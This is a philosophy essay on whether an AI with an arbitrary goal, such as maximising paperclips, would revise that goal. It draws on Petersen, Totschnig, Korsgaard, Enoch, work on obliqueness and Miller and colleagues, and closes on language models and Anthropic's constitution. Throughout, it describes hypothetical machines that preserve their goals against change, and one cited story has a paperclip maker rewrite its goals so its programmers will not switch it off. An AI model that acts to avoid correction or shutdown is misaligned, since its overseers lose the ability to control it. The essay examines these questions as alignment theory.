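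### Standards a machine might hold

Nearly everyone accepts consistency as a standard. Suppose a machine prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips, and will give up a little steel for any swap it prefers. A trader could offer it a pin for its paperclip, then a staple for the pin, then the original paperclip for the staple. The machine would end up with the same paperclip and less steel. It therefore has a reason to remove the cycle, though dropping any one of the three preferences would do that.

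A goal can also contradict itself. An example from Arbital is wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. No plan could achieve this, so a machine with that goal would have to give up one half or the other. But the goal of making as many paperclips as possible contains no contradiction, and Street's coherent eccentrics show that many other strange preferences don't either.

People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own desires. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to stop acting on it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt added that a wanton may be very good at reasoning. The paperclip maker is a wanton. A machine more like the first addict might want paperclips but wish that its goal were simpler or followed from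 some general principle. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, credit the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with pointing out that an agent that cares about the form of its utility function may want to rewrite it.

Some goals are too vague to act on without interpretation. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a C-clamp counts as a paperclip, or a clip so flimsy that it would snap at once, or a clip in a computer simulation. A machine told to maximise paperclips has to answer these questions before it can compare its plans. It would revise the goal by filling in these details, and would probably not regard this as giving anything up.

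A machine's goal might instead be to do whatever is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the right thing is to promote human welfare and a 40% chance that it is to increase knowledge. It can produce either 100 units of welfare or 120 units of knowledge, assuming both can be measured on one scale. Weighted by probability, welfare scores 60 and knowledge 48, so it works on welfare. If more philosophy leads it to reverse the probabilities, welfare scores 40 and knowledge 72, so it switches to knowledge. Its final goal hasn't changed, only its opinion about what that goal requires. If such a machine had been making paperclips, it would stop once it concluded that they had nothing to do with what is right.

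Finally, a machine may have two goals and no rule for trading one against the other. If it wants both paperclips and staples and has enough steel for a thousand of either, its goals don't determine which to make. It could choose arbitrarily, like the shopper with the soup tins. If it disliked doing this each time, it could adopt a fixed exchange rate, such as valuing one paperclip as much as two staples, and would then make paperclips. It would have added a rule to its goals without dropping either one.

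A machine holding one of these standards might well find its goal defective. But most of the changes needed to fix it are small, and several would still leave a world full of paperclips. The machine would abandon the goal only if it held a standard by which the whole goal is defective, such as a strong preference for principled goals or a wish to do what is right.

### The price of an arbitrary goal

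Goal preservation explains why a machine without such a standard keeps its goal. Arbital illustrates it with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill, he judges it by what he wants now and refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders.

Suppose the paperclip maker expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it adopts the goal of making staples, it expects to make only 10 paperclips, from wire already in the machines. It compares 1,000 with 10 and keeps its goal.

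Now give the machine a second concern. It dislikes having a goal that it judges arbitrary, and counts this as being as bad as losing L paperclips. It judges paperclips to be an arbitrary goal and, for whatever reason, judges staples not to be. Keeping the goal is then worth 1,000 − L, while switching is still worth 10, so the machine switches if

1,000 − L < 10, that is, if L > 990.

The machine might try the easier option of deleting its dislike of arbitrariness and continuing to make paperclips. The table shows how much the machine values each option when it chooses.

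| Option | No dislike of arbitrariness | L = 500 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of making paperclips | 1,000 | 500 | −1,000 |
| Keep that goal but delete the dislike | nothing to delete | 500 | −1,000 |
| Adopt the goal of making staples | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The machine would gain nothing by deleting its dislike of having an arbitrary goal. It would then be content with its 1,000 paperclips, but it is choosing by its current preferences, and its goal would still be arbitrary. Similarly, Gandhi would not be reassured to hear that the pill also removes remorse.

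The result would be different if the machine disliked the *experience* of judging its goal to be arbitrary. Deleting the dislike would end the experience, so that option would be worth the full 1,000. Guilt works similarly in people. Someone who only wants to stop feeling guilty might take a pill for it, but someone who wants not to have wronged his brother has to make amends. A designer who hoped that a machine would correct its own goal would need to build in a concern about the goal, and could easily build in a concern about the discomfort instead.

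A machine might also ask whether its dislike of arbitrariness is itself arbitrary. Suppose it decides that it is, and applies a penalty of L to each arbitrary thing it cares about. By its present values, keeping both the dislike and the paperclip goal is worth 1,000 − 2L, deleting only the dislike is worth 1,000 − L, and deleting the dislike and switching to staples is worth 10. It will always delete the dislike, but it will also switch to staples if L exceeds 990, just as before.

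The effect of L depends on how many paperclips are at stake. A penalty of 2,000 outweighs the output of a machine that expects to make 1,000. If the same machine becomes powerful enough to make a billion, the penalty is negligible, and the machine will accept having an arbitrary goal. A fixed penalty would therefore restrain the machine least when it could do the most harm. To avoid this, the penalty would have to grow with the machine's power.

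Uncertainty also weakens the penalty. If the machine is only 40% confident that its goal is arbitrary and L is 2,000, the expected penalty is 800 and keeping the goal is worth 200, which is still more than 10. It switches only once its confidence passes 49.5%. In this case, reflection could change what the machine does, since it might raise or lower its confidence.

Even a machine that wants to be rid of its goal will look for the acceptable replacement that loses it the fewest paperclips. Suppose that, besides making staples, it regards "keep loose papers together" as a principled goal and expects to make 700 paperclips in pursuing it. It would prefer this goal to staples by 690 paperclips, and would now switch if L exceeded only 300.

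The machine's standard determines which goals it accepts. If the standard requires a goal with a short description, the machine might switch to making as much wire as possible, and if it requires a goal that every agent has some use for, the machine might collect energy. Neither goal is humane. A machine that accepted only human welfare would switch to that, but engineers who knew how to write that standard could presumably have made human welfare the goal to begin with.

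### Petersen on goals a machine must learn

Petersen argues in detail that a superintelligence would probably judge its goal by a standard that leads to ethics. He starts from the vagueness of complicated goals. Nobody could write out every detail of such a goal beforehand, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. But learning a final goal looks impossible because of what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the paperclip maker revises its goal because it falls short of some standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing.

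People do seem able to improve their final goals. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, most readers think his values have changed for the better. The word "happiness" is too vague to specify what he wanted, even if we say that he always wanted it and only found a better way to get it. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between working out what your final goal is and finding means to a vaguer one. He thinks that people and machines can learn goals by seeking coherence, a good overall fit among their goals, plans and beliefs. In his view, this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a further goal.

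Coherence alone won't make a machine good. Petersen accepts Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. So he adds to his argument some beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have about what makes an agent the same agent over time.

Petersen begins with Hortense, Street's version of Parfit's man, who may have to hire thugs to carry her to the painful surgery she booked for a Tuesday. He thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference, because a single coherent agent plans on its future selves cooperating.

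The boundary of a "self" is unclear for software, because a program can copy itself, split in two or swap memories with another program. The paperclip maker would therefore see no important difference between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. Petersen argues that it will also see itself as continuing its designers' project, since they gave it their goal just as it gives its own to its successors. To find out what "paperclip" means, it will ask why they wanted paperclips, and will discover that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals in turn aren't sharply separate from other people's, so the machine will end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to what ethical reasoning is.

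The step into the past is the weakest. The paperclip maker aims its successors at paperclips because that leads to more paperclips. Serving its designers' purposes would do that only where those purposes happen to call for paperclips. A baker's daughter, though in one sense his successor, may understand that he trained her to take over the bakery and still not want to bake.

Vagueness doesn't force the machine to consult its designers either. If it has to decide whether flimsy clips count, it could ask what they had in mind or adopt whichever definition was easiest to satisfy. Both policies could be coherent. A machine would treat the first as correct only if it already wanted to be faithful to its designers, like the machine that wants to make whatever its engineer intended.

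Requiring the paperclips to be useful might not help people much either. Petersen says only that such a machine would be considerably less threatening. It would have to leave some paper and some people to use the clips. To make as many useful paperclips as possible, it might therefore keep a very large number of people alive and have them do paperwork.

Petersen accepts that his argument may not cover goals simple enough to need no learning. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, giving its alloy, shape and size within set tolerances, and a machine with the goal of making as many of these as possible could still become a superintelligence. Given this possible exception and the number of steps in his argument that must all hold, he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

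### Totschnig on goals as claims

The philosopher Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks Petersen concedes too much. Even an exact technical definition uses terms that depend on scientific theories. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so a goal that specifies an object's length depends on what we believe about light. If a theory turns out to be wrong, a goal stated in its terms may need reinterpreting or stop making sense.

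Suppose you were told to follow an old instruction to collect as much phlogiston as possible. Chemists once thought that burning things released this substance, but it doesn't exist. You could read the instruction as its writers understood it and conclude that nobody can carry it out, or you could ask what they would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. Lawyers argue similarly about old constitutions. Totschnig infers that we can't predict what a superintelligence would do with any goal we gave it, because we can't predict how it would come to understand the words.

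This seems right as a warning to anyone who expects to control a machine by wording its goal carefully, but it gives less support to the argument from arbitrariness. A machine that reinterprets "paperclip" after a revolution in physics has learned that its old description of the world was wrong, not that paperclips were an arbitrary thing to want. The new interpretation could also be stranger than the old one.

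Totschnig's other argument concerns the goal more directly. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value or principle supports it. A goal without such support is "irrelevant and moot". The machine would therefore pursue a goal that people gave it only if the goal seemed valid by the values it recognised. He thinks people judge their goals this way too. Someone who leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family may be muddled, as his opponents suggest, but she may also have changed her view of what is valuable.

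If he is right, every general intelligence holds a standard that unsupported goals fail. But he infers what governs the machine's choices from what it knows. The paperclip maker could know that people regard a goal as valid only when some value supports it, and could explain very well which goals pass. Arbital describes what happens when such a machine considers rewriting its own code. It works out how many paperclips would result from running the new code, which is a factual question, and never applies the concept of justification to its choice. Even if this meant that the machine lacked a real understanding of goals, it would still have everything it needed to make paperclips.

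Totschnig's requirement also raises the problem of where justification ends, because if a goal needs a value above it, we can ask what supports that value. He considers four accounts of where values come from: the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution, and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever account is correct. The last account seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if a machine's will is the source of its values and it wills that there be paperclips, its goal already has the support he requires.

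The computer scientist Dennis (2020) replied to him from an engineer's point of view in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. One way to build a machine that judges its goals by its values would be to arrange utility functions in a hierarchy, with "maximise paperclips" near the bottom, say, and "serve humanity" above it. When there were enough paperclips, the upper function would select something else for the lower one to maximise. Such a machine would change what it was making quite often, and most people would call it autonomous, but the function at the top would never change, so Hume's dilemma would apply to the machine too.

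Dennis does think that machines could change their final goals, but for a different reason. The usual argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly, which no agent can do, since a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. A machine might therefore take some action, such as installing a faster memory, without realising that it would alter its goal. Real systems also take short cuts, such as accepting the first plan that looks good enough, and some might deliberately alter their own utility functions as a result. These are good reasons to doubt that a real machine's goal would stay fixed for ever, but not to expect it to improve, because a goal that changes by oversight can change into anything.

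### Whether being an agent is enough

Some philosophers think that an agent can't avoid holding certain standards because they come with being an agent. Christine Korsgaard defends the best-known version of this view. According to Garnett, writing on her book *Self-Constitution*, she holds that the principles of practical reason, including the basic principles of morality, are part of what agency is, so anyone who tries to act is thereby trying to conform to them.

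A house is supposed to keep out the weather, and a builder who asks why his house should do so has not understood what he is building. Korsgaard thinks that actions have standards of the same kind. On her view, to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. You must therefore take effective means to the end, or you won't be a cause of it. You must also make sure that the cause is *you*, and not merely some impulse at work inside you. She connects the first requirement with Kant's hypothetical imperative, to take the means to our ends, and the second with his categorical imperative, to act only on principles that we could will as laws for everyone. *How We Can Be Free* likewise argues that conforming to both imperatives is part of what it is to act.

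If this is correct, a paperclip maker that destroys people violates standards it commits itself to by acting at all. The standards would apply even if it didn't dislike arbitrary goals, because they would apply to any agent that can choose.

The paperclip maker meets the first requirement, but the second is harder to apply. Korsgaard's picture fits a person who feels a craving and can either endorse or resist it. The machine has no self apart from its utility function that could do the endorsing, so we could say that its actions come entirely from itself or entirely from a force inside it. On the second reading, it may not count as an agent in her sense, though it would still destroy cities for their steel.

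*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) turns a thought like this into a general objection. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever Korsgaard says agency requires. If the shmagent is told that it can't count as an agent unless it aims to constitute itself, it replies that it is happy not to count. The rules of chess apply to you if you are playing chess, but if you would rather play a very similar game with different rules, you need a reason to play chess instead. Enoch argues that the standards that come with agency likewise bind us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that agency itself can't supply that reason.

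One reply is that people can't opt out of agency, as the shmagent does, in the way they can stop playing chess, since even deciding to do nothing is an act. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that Korsgaard's kind of view is not threatened even if nobody has a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could still give real reasons to those who are agents. This may well be a good answer to Enoch, since it seems odd to demand a reason to be an agent before accepting that anything follows from being one.

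Neither reply helps much with the paperclip maker. People may be unable to avoid agency, but engineers decide what they build, and nothing obvious prevents them from building a shmagent that plans as well as any agent. The second reply concerns what agents have reason to do, but a machine could have such a reason and ignore it, as people often do. The argument from arbitrariness works only if the machine acts on the standard. Even if Korsgaard defines agency so that every agent acts on the standard to some extent, it seems that a dangerous machine doesn't have to be an agent.

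### Goals that move as understanding grows

According to a view known as obliqueness, a mind's goals and beliefs can't be neatly separated, although the arguments so far treat them as separate parts. On this view, an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis's suggestion that intelligence and goals are independent. But more intelligence doesn't lead all agents, even superintelligent ones, to value the same things.

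One argument for this view is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a machine can send its steel to a northern factory, which would make 15 paperclips if open, or a southern one, which would make 12 if open. Exactly one of them is open. A machine that thinks both equally likely to be open and values all paperclips equally scores north at 7.5 and south at 6. A second machine thinks the northern factory is twice as likely to be open as the southern one, but values northern paperclips half as much. It scores north at 5 and south at 4. Both machines send the steel north, and they would also agree for any other numbers of paperclips, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their choices.

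Ordinary evidence would not make the two machines choose differently, since each would adjust its odds by the same factor. But suppose each reflects on its opinions, and the second decides that it never had a good reason to favour the northern factory. It moves to even odds without changing its values. North now scores 3.75 and south 6, so the machine sends the steel south. An observer who had taken it for the first machine would wrongly think that it now cared less about northern paperclips.

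So when a machine reflects, it may be unclear whether it has changed its mind about the facts or about what it wants. Designers who hoped to fix the goal and let only the beliefs improve might find that they had misjudged which parts of the machine were goal and which were belief. Human brains don't seem to separate the two cleanly either. People take in new values through language and argument, and can't always say whether they wanted something for its own sake or for what it brought them.

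Another argument for obliqueness bears more directly on arbitrariness. People who think hard about value often notice that two things they treated differently are alike. Someone may care a great deal about keeping the particular atoms she is made of, until she learns that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and that her body replaces many of them. A superintelligence would notice far more of these similarities, and might change its values to treat similar things alike.

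An agent that learned about atoms might revise its values if it was disposed to treat like cases alike. People who revise their values this way usually have that disposition, and learning about atoms gives them new cases to apply it to. The flagpole machine lacks it. The machine knows that a paperclip an inch outside the line is just like one an inch inside, but values only the second. Obliqueness is most convincing as a forecast about minds as untidy as ours, in which such dispositions are mixed up with everything else. Even then, it doesn't specify how those minds' values will change, and its proponents don't usually promise that the values will become humane.

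### Changing a goal for advantage

A machine can also have an excellent reason to change its final goal even when it finds nothing wrong with the goal. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maker, can read its code, and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the paperclip maker obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

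Häggström notes that the threat would work on a machine that followed either of the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory whose developers wanted, among other things, agents that could make themselves immune to blackmail. But even a machine that gave in would have given up its goal for something it valued highly, without learning that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips.

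Miller and colleagues describe gentler cases, in which a machine changes its goal to become trustworthy. In one, Alice can be nice or mean to the machine, and the machine promises her a reward for being nice. She is mean because she foresees that once she has been nice, the machine will have no further reason to give her the reward.

Changing its goal could get the machine more paperclips. Suppose it gets 100 if Alice is nice and none if she is mean, and giving her the promised reward uses up 10. With its original goal, it gets none. But suppose it visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50. If Alice is nice, keeping the promise is then worth 90 and breaking it is worth 50, so the machine will give the reward. Alice can see this and is nice. The machine ends up with 90 paperclips instead of none, so the change is good by its original goal.

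Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to cover most such changes. The machine must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The second condition fails for a machine so powerful that nobody else can affect its plans, so the superintelligence that people fear most has the least reason to make such a change. Among many evenly matched machines fighting for survival, each might give up nearly all of its original goal. They could all end up wanting almost the same things, with a paperclip maximizer keeping only a minor interest in paperclips.

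These changes can last. In a story that opens the paper, a paperclip maker adds its programmers' wishes to its utility function so that they won't switch it off, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is strong enough to ignore everyone, it no longer wants to. It spends resources searching its own code for a hidden mechanism that might turn it back into a pure paperclip maker, because that would be a disaster by its new goal.

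The machine began by caring only about paperclips, thought about its situation, and came to care about people, which an onlooker could easily mistake for a moral awakening. It made the first change because being switched off would have meant fewer paperclips, and it never judged paperclips to be arbitrary. If the programmers had been unable to switch it off, the same intelligence would have led it to keep its old goal.

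### Language models and their own values

Researchers such as Mazeika, Ajavi and their colleagues have tested whether language models are consistent, but not whether the models want to be. A model could have consistent preferences without caring about consistency, or it could contradict itself but try to stop if someone pointed this out. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show a model its contradictions and see what it did about them without being asked.

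In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, published a constitution describing the character and values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic writes there that it hopes Claude will examine these values and, on careful reflection, endorse them, and that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. A model that adopted this aim would have a standard of its own, endorsement on careful reflection, that its values could fail to meet.

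Publishing that hope doesn't show that Claude holds the standard. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so a model that says it endorses its values may only have learned to say so. Better evidence would be a model giving up something it otherwise wanted because, on reflection, it could not endorse wanting it.
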